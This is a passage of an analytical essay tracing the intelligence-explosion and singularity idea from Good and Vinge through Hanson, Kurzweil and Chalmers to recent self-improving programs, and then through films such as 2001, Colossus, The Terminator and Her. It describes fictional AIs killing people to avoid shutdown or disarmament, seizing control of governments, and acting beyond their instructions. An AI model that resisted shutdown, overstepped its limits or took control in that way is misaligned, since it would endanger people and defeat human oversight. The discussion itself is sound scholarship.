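Vinge uses the stories mainly as illustrations, and his forecast does not depend on them. He cites Frank Herbert's *Dune* for a law against thinking machines, and Greg Bear's *Blood Music* for a world that changes within hours. But he relies almost entirely on fiction to support his claim that recognition of the coming change spread from the 1960s to the 1980s. He cites his own *Bookworm, Run!*, a novel by the Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén, *Blood Music* and the *Omni* column. He then suggests that science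 fiction writers may have "felt the first concrete impact", because those who tried to work out what technology would do kept meeting "an opaque wall across the future".

A slightly different version appeared in the winter 1993 issue of *Whole Earth Review*, a magazine for general readers. An edited text titled *Technological Singularity*, which appears to be that version, is shorter. It leaves out the abstract, the Meta-Golden Rule and the references to *Dune* and *Blood Music* in the main argument. Its treatment of sources is also different:

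| | NASA paper | Edited text |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered references | 30 | 12 |
| Fiction among them | 9 | 0 |
| Separate list of other sources | None | 18 |
| Fiction in that list | None | 10 |

The text for general readers therefore looks more academic than the one for scientists. Its numbered references include no stories.

Vinge also wrote that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity" but seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the idea, and without it he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". However, he was too quick to attribute Ulam's wording to von Neumann.

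Vinge wrote that Good had "captured the essence of the runaway" but had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences". This is fair to the passage Vinge quoted, but not to Good's work as a whole. In 1959 Good had mentioned the extermination of the human race, and elsewhere in the 1965 paper he said that an ultraintelligent machine might make people redundant.

When Vinge quoted Good, he replaced Good's two sentences about science fiction with an ellipsis. The ellipsis also omits nearly everything else in the paper, because the quotation resumes in Good's conclusions, with his forecast for the twentieth century. Vinge had no obvious reason to hide the remark about science fiction, which would have supported what he was about to say about science fiction writers. He also left out Good's remark about an "unimaginable" transformation of society, which came close to Vinge's main claim.

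Vinge may not have remembered all of Good's paper clearly in 1993. In a note to the 2003 annotations, he says he had since taken "a close look" at it and found it even more insightful than the quotation suggested. Good had already proposed chess teams of people and computers, one of the projects on Vinge's list. Vinge also added a bracketed comment to the quotation to mark where he had left out Good's references to his own earlier papers, but he did not restore the sentences on science fiction.

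## How academics took up the idea after 1993

Five years after Vinge's symposium paper, the economist Robin Hanson thought that people had talked about the singularity thousands of times but rarely stayed on the subject long enough to criticize it. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version, and *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* reports that 13 did. They came from both scholarship and science fiction, the two fields Vinge worked in, and included Bostrom, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford and the novelist David Brin. Hanson had also invited Good, Minsky and Moravec, but none of them contributed. A two-week open discussion followed in September 1998 on the email list of the Extropians, a movement that hoped to use technology to overcome human limits.

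### The comments on Vinge

Hanson's own comment attacked the claim that smarter machines would build still smarter ones ever faster. He argued that believers imagined an engineer repeatedly making itself 1 per cent smarter, and assumed that each improvement would be equally hard. On that assumption, intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. But engineers usually make the easiest improvements first. Average IQ scores had risen for about a century without accelerating. Computers had made chip designers much more capable, but chips had not improved any faster, because they had become harder to design.

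The philosopher Max More was certain that machines would reach human-level intelligence, but he doubted that they would quickly go far beyond it. He pointed out that people already have human-level intelligence, yet cognitive scientists have not managed to raise it. A superintelligence would also need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and companies, so he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity".

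Yudkowsky took the opposite view, writing that a self-improving program might start far below the human level and complete the whole process in a fraction of a second. His T-shirts carried the slogan "Singularity 2005", though he called that a target, not a prediction. He described the feedback vividly but did not explain why each improvement would be as easy to find as the last, which Hanson doubted.

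The prediction horizon had even fewer defenders. Bostrom thought it was a mistake to make unpredictability part of the definition, because if nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody would have a reason to try to make it turn out well. He predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also expected the world to reflect whatever values the superintelligence's makers had given it, unless they made a serious mistake. Hanson objected to Vinge's comparison with a goldfish. He argued that a goldfish fails to understand people because it cannot think abstractly at all, but people can, so someone could explain a more capable mind to them.

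In his replies, Vinge conceded a good deal, restating the horizon as a claim that progress after superhuman intelligence would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. He still intuitively favoured the stronger claim, but increasingly found a milder picture plausible, in which the conscious part of a superhuman mind is no deeper than a person's but a vast unconscious organization gives it extraordinarily good intuition. The replies also contain Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law, the rule about software that he added to his paper five years later.

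On 7 September Hanson told the email list he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally. He thought the central disagreement was now about timing. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) argued that an economy can grow in a slow mode, in which people's impatience limits investment, or a fast mode, in which only the world's wealth limits it. He wrote that historical trends suggested a switch to the fast mode in roughly a century and a half.

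The discussion soon moved on from timing. By 16 September Hanson had conceded defeat, in a message that Lorrey (1998) quoted in *Re: Singularity: Vinge responds*. Hanson complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". That is a fair description of what was left after Vinge's concessions, though the 1993 paper had also claimed that the steps would come faster and faster. Fifteen years later, eight of the commentators republished their comments in *The Transhumanist Reader* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013).

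### Kurzweil's exponential curves

Kurzweil reached many more readers with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He argued that technology as a whole keeps growing exponentially because when one technology nears its limits, another takes over. Good thought a self-improving machine would cause the break, whereas Kurzweil sees such a machine as one stage of a much longer curve. Kurzweil dates human-level artificial intelligence to 2030, according to Chalmers, and the singularity to about 2045, according to Walsh.

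Kurzweil chose 2045 because he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be about a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence. An exponential curve does not become infinite at any finite date, so the year depends on the threshold chosen. If machine intelligence doubled annually, a threshold of a million times would have given 2035.

### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers wanted to give the intelligence explosion a more rigorous form and bring it to the attention of philosophers and scientists. He gave talks on it in 2009, and after one of them Rationally Speaking (2009), a blog, complained that he had refused to define his terms. The version he published in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2010 defines all of them. AI is a machine that matches or exceeds an ordinary person, and AI+ is one that exceeds every person. AI++ exceeds the cleverest person by at least as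 much as that person exceeds a mouse. The argument then goes as follows:

1. People will create AI within centuries.
2. Within decades of AI, there will be AI+.
3. Within decades of AI+, there will be AI++.
4. Therefore AI++ will exist within centuries.

Each step in Chalmers's argument holds only if no "defeater" intervenes, meaning something that keeps people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers defined the term narrowly because the conclusion would be nearly empty if anything that prevents a singularity counted as a defeater. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI before about 2040, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

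For the first premise, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Bostrom and Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, found a weakness in the argument from evolution. Intelligence might be an extremely rare accident, but people would still find that it had evolved on their own planet, because otherwise they would not exist. Chalmers accepted that, given such doubts, it was best to rely mainly on the argument from brain simulation.

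That choice makes the second premise harder to defend, because the premise requires an "extendible" method, one that engineers can easily improve to get a more intelligent machine. Simulating a brain is not clearly extendible, since a more accurate copy of an ordinary brain is still an ordinary brain. Chalmers replied that simulated brains on fast computers could help people find an extendible method, such as machine learning. This is plausible, but it makes the second premise depend on a further discovery.

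The third premise is a precise version of Good's feedback loop. AI₁ is the first AI+ machine, AI₀ is its maker, and AI₁ is δ times as intelligent as AI₀, where δ is greater than 1. Chalmers assumed proportionality, meaning that if one designer is δ times as intelligent as another, the best machine it can design is at least δ times as intelligent as the best the other can design. AI₀ could design AI₁, so AI₁ can design a machine at least δ times as intelligent as itself. The same applies to that machine, and after n generations intelligence has grown by a factor of at least δⁿ.

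Some critics deny that intelligence is a single, measurable thing. Chalmers therefore restated the argument for any ability that helps a system create other systems with more of the same ability, as programming perhaps does. An explosion in programming ability would matter to people only if other abilities rose with it, and he thought this more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

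### Fifty generations

Chalmers considered proportionality his most crucial assumption. To show how it might fail, he described a machine that is 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker but can improve the next generation by only 5 per cent, and the one after by 2.5 per cent. The table compares this with steady gains of 10 per cent and with an intermediate case in which the nth gain is 10/n per cent. In each case the maker's intelligence is 1.

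| Generations | Every gain is 10% | Gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% ... | Gains of 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% ... |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| 20 | 6.73 | 1.21 | 1.42 |
| 50 | 117 | 1.21 | 1.56 |

Steady gains multiply intelligence about 117 times in 50 generations. Gains that halve each time never raise it past about 1.21 times its starting level, and nearly all of that improvement comes in the first five generations. In the last column, intelligence has no ceiling, but a hundredfold gain would take about 60 billion billion generations. Gains that shrink slowly are therefore enough to prevent an explosion in practice, so a sceptic doesn't need to prove that intelligence has a limit.

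The table shows generations, not years. If each generation took two years, 50 of them would take a century, which is longer than the "decades" in Chalmers's third premise. For a hundredfold gain in 30 years, a new generation would have to appear about every seven months.

Chalmers expected AI+ to run on much faster hardware, and he considered a case in which each machine is twice as fast as its maker and 10 per cent more intelligent. If the first generation took two years, the endless series would again fit into four. But after 20 generations the machines would be less than seven times as intelligent, and the next 30, which bring most of the growth in the table, would have to fit into about two minutes. Chalmers accepted that physical laws rule out an infinite process and claimed only that it could go far beyond human ability.

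### The 26 commentaries

The journal published 26 commentaries on the paper, and Chalmers counted their positions in his reply. About four thought a singularity likely, another eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and seven were thoroughly sceptical. The journal had solicited the commentaries, so the count is weak evidence of what scholars in general thought. Chalmers was less satisfied with the quality of the opposition, because only three of the seven thorough sceptics addressed his arguments in detail.

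One of those three, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, objected that a series of ever smaller gains can approach a limit, as in the second column of gains in the table. Chalmers replied that he had defined each new machine as better than the last by at least a fixed amount, so shrinking gains don't meet his definition. This defends the logic of the argument, but a definition can't show that such machines are possible. McDermott's objection then applies to the premise that each machine can build the next.

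Hanson's objection had changed since 1998. He now thought the conclusion too weak to be interesting, because rising IQ scores and cultural progress would eventually produce the same growth in intelligence without AI. Chalmers replied that at 3 points a decade, IQ scores would rise by 90 points in 300 years, which might produce people comparable to AI+ but not a gap nearly as large as the one between a human and a mouse.

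The philosopher Jesse Prinz argued that the reasoning proved too much. He suggested that if a singularity is likely, it has probably happened already, and people are living in a simulation run by superintelligent beings, who would destroy humanity before it became a threat to them. Chalmers thought these beings would probably run millions of simulations without watching any of them, and so would have no reason to intervene.

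Chalmers thought that if anything prevented a singularity, it would most likely be people or machines choosing not to continue. When he raised this with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, they thought their government would not block the research, because a foreign power might then create AI+ first. Vinge had made the same prediction about governments in 1993.

### Whether improvement gets harder

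Walsh expected machines to surpass people in 30 or 40 years but doubted that runaway improvement would follow. He argued that proponents confuse intelligence at a task with the ability to improve that intelligence. For example, deep learning, the use of large neural networks, had greatly improved speech recognition without improving deep learning itself. Most people likewise find it easier to get better at one task than at learning in general. This bears on Chalmers's second premise, because a method that people can extend only slowly and painfully would not lead to AI+ soon after AI.

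Walsh also argued that faster computers help little with some problems. If adding one item to a problem doubles the work of solving it, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more items in the same time. He conceded that programs often find good approximate solutions to such problems. The limit also applies to people, so it does not stop machines from surpassing them.

Thorstad put the burden of proof on the defenders. Chalmers had supported proportionality by comparing Turing, who designed a computer, with an ordinary person, who would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replied that this is a single case from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, and that it equates intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer.

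Chalmers's paper contains a partial answer. Proportionality has to hold for only one type of system, and only for enough generations to reach AI++. If each generation improves on the last by 10 per cent, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations. Thorstad therefore needs to show that growth would slow before systems reach AI++, not just that it would slow eventually.

He offered evidence from other fields that it might. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. The productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept to Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, only by spending far more on research.

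The figures for chips can also support the other side. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, so each doubling needed only about 14 per cent more research than the one before. In Solomonoff's loop, the same money buys twice as many machine researchers each time computing costs halve. If AI research got harder at the same rate as chip research, the number of researchers would grow much faster than the amount of research needed, so the added difficulty would slow the loop but not stop it.

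That calculation assumes that machines can do every part of the research, and Thorstad's objection to this assumption is stronger. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth stays as slow as before, the whole process is only ten times as fast. Mining, building factories and generating electricity could all be part of the slow tenth. A loop that improves only software would avoid some of these delays, but experiments would still slow it down.

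Thorstad also cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power had produced only linear gains in several fields, including chess, Go and weather prediction. The evidence from games is weaker than it looks, because chess and Go ratings use the Elo scale, on which every additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten. A linear rise in rating therefore means exponential growth in those odds.

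Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) expresses the dispute as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the machine, and recalcitrance is the effort each further unit of improvement takes. An intelligence explosion requires optimization power to stay high while recalcitrance stays low. Bostrom gave examples of low recalcitrance, such as the quick improvements engineers might make to the first simulated brain. Thorstad accepted that such gains might come quickly at first, but saw no reason to think they would last long enough to produce a superintelligence.

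Thorstad criticised only the claims about intelligence. For weaker claims about economic growth, he referred readers to the economist William Nordhaus, who tested in 2021 whether computers and AI were about to make the whole economy grow much faster. If computing can easily replace labour and other inputs, cheaper computing can speed up growth throughout the economy. Otherwise, those inputs limit growth. Nordhaus did not find accelerating productivity, which would be one sign of an approaching singularity, and he concluded from his tests as a whole that a singularity was not near. His tests would miss an intelligence explosion that had not yet begun to affect the economy, such as one still confined to a laboratory.

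### Programs that improve themselves

By the 2020s researchers had built programs that do some of their own improving. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman discusses three of them. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, describes how they differ:

- AlphaZero became better at chess and Go by playing against itself, but people designed the way it learned, and that stayed fixed.
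- AlphaEvolve proposes and evaluates changes to algorithms, including some used to train the language model on which it runs.
- The Darwin Gödel Machine repeatedly changes its own programming software and tests the results, and some of its changes make it better at making later ones.

Walsh remarked in 2016 that deep learning had not improved itself, but AlphaEvolve has made that remark out of date. The Darwin Gödel Machine contains a real feedback loop, since the improved program makes some of the later improvements. An intelligence explosion would also require the gains to stay large from one round to the next. Klainerman thinks these systems do not come close to showing a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence, but he gives no figures for how their gains change over successive rounds. Such figures would be the best evidence for deciding which column of the table the systems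 resemble.

He compares the problem with attempts to create life in a laboratory. Chemists have made many of the components but cannot get them to sustain one another, and he thinks improving parts of an AI system under human direction is equally far from creating a system that improves itself without help. But an explosion does not require a system to improve itself without help. The research community Solomonoff described included both people and machines, and its growth still accelerated.

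Klainerman also doubts that a program trained to do well on goals people set could produce a new scientific framework, such as general relativity. Such a limit would count against an ultraintelligent machine in Good's sense, which must surpass people in every intellectual activity. It would count less against the loop, because many small engineering improvements can compound without a new framework, as they did in computer chips.

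Mathematicians disagree about how far machines have already come. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and on 6 October it released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts written by AI. Before these announcements, the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman had predicted that AI would surpass humans at mathematics within a few years, including at proposing conjectures and useful definitions. Klainerman calls this prediction irresponsible. He accepts that many of the new results are correct, but argues that proving theorems matters less than discovering concepts.

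### Who gets the credit

Recent authors often combine the contributions of Good and Vinge. Klainerman traces current warnings about extinction to Vinge's 1983 *Omni* column and presents recursive self-improvement as the mechanism behind it. But the column's central passage does not include this feedback loop. Klainerman later adds that Vinge adopted an argument Good had made in 1965 about machines taking over invention, which is true of Vinge's 1993 paper.

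Public figures tend to borrow the ideas without naming anyone. In a 2014 interview that Walsh quotes, the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that AI could "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate", which is Good's loop. In February 2025 Elon Musk wrote that humanity was "on the event horizon of the singularity". That June, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Both used the black hole comparison that Vinge had brought to the subject, but Vinge had used it to stand for what people cannot know. Klainerman reads Musk's and Altman's event horizon as a point of no return. Altman's sentence supports this reading, since he confidently describes what is happening past the horizon.

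Philosophers have been more willing to credit fiction. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, More says that Vinge popularized the term with his novel *Marooned in Realtime*. Chalmers credits Good with the basic argument but cites Campbell's *The Last Evolution* as an earlier version of the scenario. In his reply to the commentaries, he adds that very few works of science fiction contain a recursive explosion, that Campbell's probably comes closest, and that Vinge's contain less of it than one might expect. Chalmers recalls people designing the machines and using them to defend themselves in Campbell's story, but in the story itself the machines do most of the designing and the people die.

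Chalmers, who wrote the best-known philosophical paper on the subject, gives an account of how he came to it that shows how hard it is to trace the idea to one source. As a graduate student in the early 1990s, he felt that he had thought of the intelligence explosion himself, though he had read Moravec's *Mind Children* and now thinks that others probably influenced him. He first met the word "singularity" in 1997, on Yudkowsky's website. Yudkowsky had read Vinge's fiction, and wrote in his 1998 comment for Hanson's collection that he had learned how he would spend the rest of his life when he read Vinge's *True Names*.

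## How films and fiction since 1965 portray machine intelligence

Yudkowsky learned of the singularity from Vinge's fiction, but most people know superhuman machines from films. Good and Vinge described machines that become dangerous by getting better and better at creating intelligence. Few of the best-known films completely fit the stereotype, in which a machine becomes conscious, attacks people out of hatred or self-defence, fights them with robots and loses. Two of the five films discussed here include self-improvement, and Good worked on a third.

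### HAL and the missing prologue

In Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), a computer called HAL 9000 runs a spaceship on its way to Jupiter. HAL reports a fault in the antenna, but the astronauts Dave Bowman and Frank Poole can't find one. They shut themselves in a pod and agree to disconnect HAL if it is wrong, but it reads their lips through the window. HAL kills Poole and three crew members in hibernation, and Bowman then shuts HAL down by removing its memory modules.

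Nerdist's *Douglas Rain, the Voice of HAL in 2001, Has Died* attributes the murders to HAL's failure to reconcile its orders to hide crucial information from the crew. Kubrick only hints at this in the film, but his co-writer, Arthur C. Clarke, explains it explicitly in his novel *2001*. HAL is dangerous because it has conflicting orders and wants to keep running. It never improves itself, and one man with a hand tool ends the crisis after a few days.

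Good's work for Kubrick is well documented. Barnes (2005), in *2001 The Secrets of Kubrick's Classic*, lists him among 21 scientists who gave interviews in 1966 for a planned prologue. Banks, in *A Conversation with I. J. Good*, includes a photograph of him at the studios in Borehamwood, north of London, during production. Virginia Tech, his later employer, says he advised Kubrick before moving to the United States in 1967, but the obituary *Professor Jack Good* describes this work as one of his first assignments in America. The 1966 interview supports the earlier date, though he could have advised Kubrick more than once.

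Good's influence on the film is harder to establish. The Guardian's *Irving John "Jack" Good* says he must have seemed the obvious man to consult, and Virginia Tech presumes that HAL owed much to him, but neither describes any particular advice he gave. Barnes reports that Good suggested computers might have personality traits. Good stood by the idea in 2005, joking that "My Windows 98 computer tells lies" and that people would call such behaviour neurotic in a human. HAL also misleads people and breaks down, so this idea fits the film better than the intelligence explosion does.

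The obituary also says that Clarke quoted Good's 1965 paper in the novel to explain how HAL acquired a mind of its own. Clarke's passage acknowledges Good rather than quoting him. It imagines Minsky and Good showing in the 1980s how neural networks could grow themselves, with results too complex for anyone to understand in detail. Clarke used Good's explanation of how to build an intelligent machine but left out the part about what that machine would build next. Minsky also advised Kubrick, and in *Advising Stanley Kubrick on "2001: A Space Odyssey"* he recalls doubting that computers would understand very well what they were saying.

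Kubrick cut a prologue of interviews with scientists that came closer to Good's argument. His assistant Tony Frewin told Barnes that Kubrick wanted the scientists to show that extraterrestrial life was a serious question, because audiences associated science fiction with bug-eyed monsters. Scraps from the Loft reproduces some of the interview transcripts from Jerome Agel's 1970 book on the making of the film. In one, the physicist Gerald Feinberg hopes that the superintelligent machine "isn't literally mankind's last invention", which sounds like a reply to Good. Feinberg expected machines to have only the motives that people gave them. He said that if they started improving themselves, the results would be "as much our inventions as theirs".

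If Kubrick had kept those remarks, audiences would have heard about self-improving machines before they met HAL. In another interview, Frederick Durant of the Smithsonian Institution imagined machines that develop neuroses, as HAL seems to, and machines that take over some decisions of state.

The unseen aliens in *2001* are more intelligent than HAL. They have left black slabs on Earth, on the Moon and near Jupiter, and at the end they transform Bowman into something that no character explains. Barnes quotes Clarke as saying, "If you understand 2001 completely, we failed." People in the film can understand and defeat HAL, but not the aliens.

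### A computer that wins

*Colossus* (1966), a novel by the British author D. F. Jones, is about a machine that takes over government decisions. Joseph Sargent filmed it in 1970 as *Colossus: The Forbin Project*. The scientist Charles Forbin builds a computer inside a mountain and gives it sole control of American nuclear weapons. The computer soon discovers that the Soviet Union has a similar machine, Guardian, and demands a connection to it.

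In the film, the machines begin with simple multiplication and quickly reach mathematics that no human knows. They then develop a language that their makers cannot read. When the two governments cut the connection, each machine launches a missile. The governments restore the link too late to save a Soviet town. The machines merge, and Colossus orders people to build a larger installation to its design.

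This story contains at least two steps of self-improvement. Colossus becomes more capable by working with Guardian, then uses that ability to design a more powerful machine. The film ends before anyone builds the new machine, so it doesn't show whether that machine would design a better one. But it comes much closer to Good's argument than *2001* does, and it came out only five years after his paper.

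The danger also resembles Good's fear of an ultraintelligent machine that isn't docile. Colossus's makers told it to prevent war, and it decides, without hating anyone, that the best way to do this is to rule the world. It kills people who try to disarm it because it needs its missiles to carry out its task. It takes control within days of its activation, and people fail to stop it. Forbin understands its orders and threats, though he can't follow its mathematics.

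Jones's title is also the name of the codebreaking computers that Good worked on at Bletchley Park. The British government still kept those machines secret in 1966, so the match is probably a coincidence.

### Skynet and the Matrix

James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) fits the stereotype best. Skynet, a computer that runs American defences, becomes intelligent, sees all people as a threat and starts a nuclear war. Decades later, people are winning, so Skynet sends a robot with human skin back to 1984 to kill Sarah Connor, the future mother of their leader. Connor crushes the robot, which the Irish Times (2024) calls "seemingly unkillable", in a hydraulic press.

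In *The Terminator*, Skynet decides to exterminate humanity in a microsecond, according to the soldier who comes back to protect Connor, but about three decades later it still hasn't succeeded. A machine that improved as fast as Good expected would have had plenty of time to design weapons that people couldn't resist.

In *Terminator 2* (1991), Cameron added a period in which Skynet's abilities grow. It learns "at a geometric rate" for 25 days, becomes self-aware, and attacks when its operators try to switch it off. A geometric rate is exponential rather than hyperbolic, and no character mentions Skynet redesigning itself.

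In the sequel, engineers develop Skynet's technology from the remains of the first robot, which Skynet sent back from the future. Skynet therefore helps to cause its own existence. This loop differs from self-improvement because it is a single closed history, with no successive rounds in which the technology could get better.

In *The Matrix* (1999), by Lana and Lilly Wachowski, people create a conscious machine that produces "an entire race of machines". A war follows, and nobody remembers who started it. The machines now grow people as a source of energy and keep their minds in a simulation of 1999. One program, Agent Smith, hates people and compares them to a virus. He also compares them to dinosaurs whose time has passed, which is nearly Butler's argument of 1863.

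In *The Matrix* (1999), one machine makes others, but the characters never say that the later machines are better designers. About two centuries after the war began, the hero, Neo, can still fight the machines. His teacher Morpheus explains that he can win because the Agents' speed and strength depend on the rules of the simulation, which a person can learn to break. Neo destroys Agent Smith at the end of the film, but the war continues.

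### A machine that leaves

Of the five films, Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013) is the closest to Vinge's argument. Theodore Twombly, a lonely man who writes letters for other people, buys an operating system that its makers sell as conscious. The system, which has a voice but no body, names itself Samantha, and the two fall in love.

At first Samantha, the operating system in *Her*, acts like a clever assistant. Culture Matters points out that she collects Theodore's letters into a book and, posing as him, sends it to a publisher without his knowledge. Nobody gets hurt, but she has already gone beyond her instructions.

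Samantha then outgrows Theodore. She and other operating systems build a new version of the dead philosopher Alan Watts and talk with it in ways she can't put into words. They write an upgrade that lets them run without matter. She tells Theodore that she is talking with 8,316 others at the same time and is in love with 641 of them. All the operating systems then leave together. Samantha compares her relationship with Theodore to a book whose words keep moving further apart, and says that where she is going is too hard to explain.

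The programs in *Her* repeatedly improve their own workings and then go further. This takes months, which is slower than Vinge's "blink of an eye" but much faster than the war in *The Terminator*. It also ends at a prediction horizon, because Theodore can't understand where the programs are going. *Time* writes that Samantha understands everything except why her owner sometimes fails to see her as effectively human. That describes part of the film, but by the end Theodore can't understand her.

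### What Good and Vinge did without

The table compares the five films with Good's 1965 paper and Vinge's 1993 paper.

| Work | Does a machine wake up? | Hatred or self-defence? | Robot body? | Do people win? | Repeated self-improvement? | Can people understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | No | No | Yes, to help teachers | No | Yes | Perhaps not |
| Vinge, 1993 | Yes, in two of four routes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
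| *2001* | No | Self-defence | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| *Colossus* | It unexpectedly develops a will | Self-defence, for the sake of its task | No | No | At least two steps | Its orders, but not its mathematics |
| *The Terminator* | Yes | Self-defence | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| *The Matrix* | People create it conscious | Both | Yes | One battle | Not shown | Yes |
| *Her* | Its makers sell it as conscious | No | No | No contest | Yes | Less and less |

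Good and Vinge both did without hatred, self-defence and human victory. For Good, a machine needed no grudge against people to make them redundant.

The other two features, a body and consciousness, appear in scholars' writing as well as in films. Good wanted his machine to have a robot body, and Vinge wrote of machines that "wake up", as films do. His argument doesn't depend on consciousness, so the phrase made his forecast sound more like *The Terminator* than it needed to.

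Journalists made the robot body seem more important than it is. In *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, told Scientific American that when the institute began discussing those risks, "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it". Bodies may also help audiences recognize intelligence. A computational study of science fiction, summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, found that a humanlike figure makes a machine appear more intelligent. HAL and Samantha have no humanlike figure, but both have human voices.

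### What surveys of fiction have found

Five famous films are a small sample, and people who remember them may forget the friendly machines. Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies* used a large collection of plot summaries and found that AI was a villain about half the time, a share that had stayed constant for seventy years. This counts against the idea that films nearly always make machines evil. But it doesn't show how often the machines improve themselves, because a machine can be a villain without being cleverer than the hero.

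Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works of fiction and nonfiction. They sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: people live much longer | Inhumanity: people lose their identity |
| Ease: people no longer have to work | Obsolescence: people become redundant |
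| Gratification: machines fulfil people's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to one another |
| Dominance: machines give their owners power over others | Uprising: machines turn against people |

In *Colossus*, the American government builds a computer to dominate its rivals but loses control of it. In *Her*, Theodore finds an AI companion who meets his needs better than people do.

The scheme also covers the outcomes that Good and Vinge discussed. Good's last invention could bring both ease and obsolescence, and Vinge's amplified people might lose their identity. But none of the four pairs captures the distinctions that matter most for the singularity, between a machine that engineers improve and one that improves itself, and between a future that people dislike and one that they can't understand. Cave and Dihal also combined fiction with nonfiction, so their categories can't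 show how the two differ.

In *Imagining AI futures in mainstream cinema*, Valdivia Alonso (2026) examined nine films with at least 200,000 votes each on IMDb. Rebellious machines tended to appear in very violent films and to be independent forms of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do a wide range of tasks, as people can). Films with limited violence, in which machines did caring or managerial work, tended to show humans and machines coexisting.

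Nine films can illustrate a pattern but can't show how common it is, and requiring a minimum number of votes excludes obscure films that might be less violent. The link between rebellion and independence is also partly logical, because a program that can't act on its own can't rebel. Dihal explains in a lecture at Cambridge that machines need humanlike qualities to fulfill people's hopes for AI, and that those qualities also give them the autonomy to refuse. Good's condition that the first ultraintelligent machine be "docile" raises the same difficulty.

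In a second article, *AI at war on screen*, Valdivia Alonso (2026) found that films about AI and armed conflict commonly end by making the world governable again, often by leaving parts of the conflict out of public view. The human victory in *The Terminator* is an example of the world becoming governable again, and *Colossus* is an exception.

These studies give good evidence that films often contain rebellion and restored control, but they don't measure how many contain repeated self-improvement. The best evidence for that is still Chalmers's impression that very few works of science fiction contain it, and examples such as these five films.

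Cave and Dihal also argue that such portrayals, even those that have little to do with the real technology, can influence how people develop and regulate AI. There are signs of this. Dihal notes in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* that a US Navy report referred to Asimov's laws of robotics, which she calls "a storytelling device". *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a research project on using science fiction to improve robot behaviour, draws on a list of more than 700 works, including popular science.

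### Why thrillers hold machines back

Viewers of a thriller have to know roughly what the opponent wants, what it can do and what might stop it, or they can't tell whether the hero's choices are wise. They also have to believe that the hero could win. Good's ultraintelligent machine would be better than any person at planning a war and guessing what its enemies will do. A hero could beat it only through luck or a large advantage unrelated to intelligence.

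Rapid improvement makes the problem worse. In the earlier example of hyperbolic growth, capability is 4/(4 − t), where t is time in years. Suppose people have a capability of 1,000 on this scale, and a fight is reasonably even while the machine's capability is between 500 and 2,000. The machine would pass through that range in about two days. If its capability doubled every two years instead, it would take four years. For a war to stay even for three decades, the machine would have to improve very slowly or stop improving.

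Cameron and the Wachowskis limit what their machines can do. Skynet's intelligence jumps once and then stays close enough to the human level for people to defeat it. The Agents in *The Matrix* have to obey rules that Neo can break. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Bowman can shut down HAL because he can reach its memory modules. Asimov's laws serve a similar purpose in his robot stories by letting readers work out what a robot will do. A storyteller can decide how well such rules work, though Vinge thought built-in rules would fail to control a superhuman machine.

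Hatred and self-defence are useful motives for a fictional machine because audiences understand them. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, HAL reads the astronauts' lips and learns that they may disconnect it, so the audience can predict that it will kill to survive. A machine that destroyed people as a side effect of a project they couldn't understand might be more dangerous, but the human characters would have little to argue with it about.

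This explanation works for thrillers but not for all drama. In *Colossus*, Sargent lets the machine win but keeps up the suspense by giving Forbin a secret plan to disarm it. *Her* is a love story, so Jonze doesn't need a fair fight. He can make Samantha as intelligent as he likes, because the audience only has to understand what Theodore loses.

### Two books beyond the horizon

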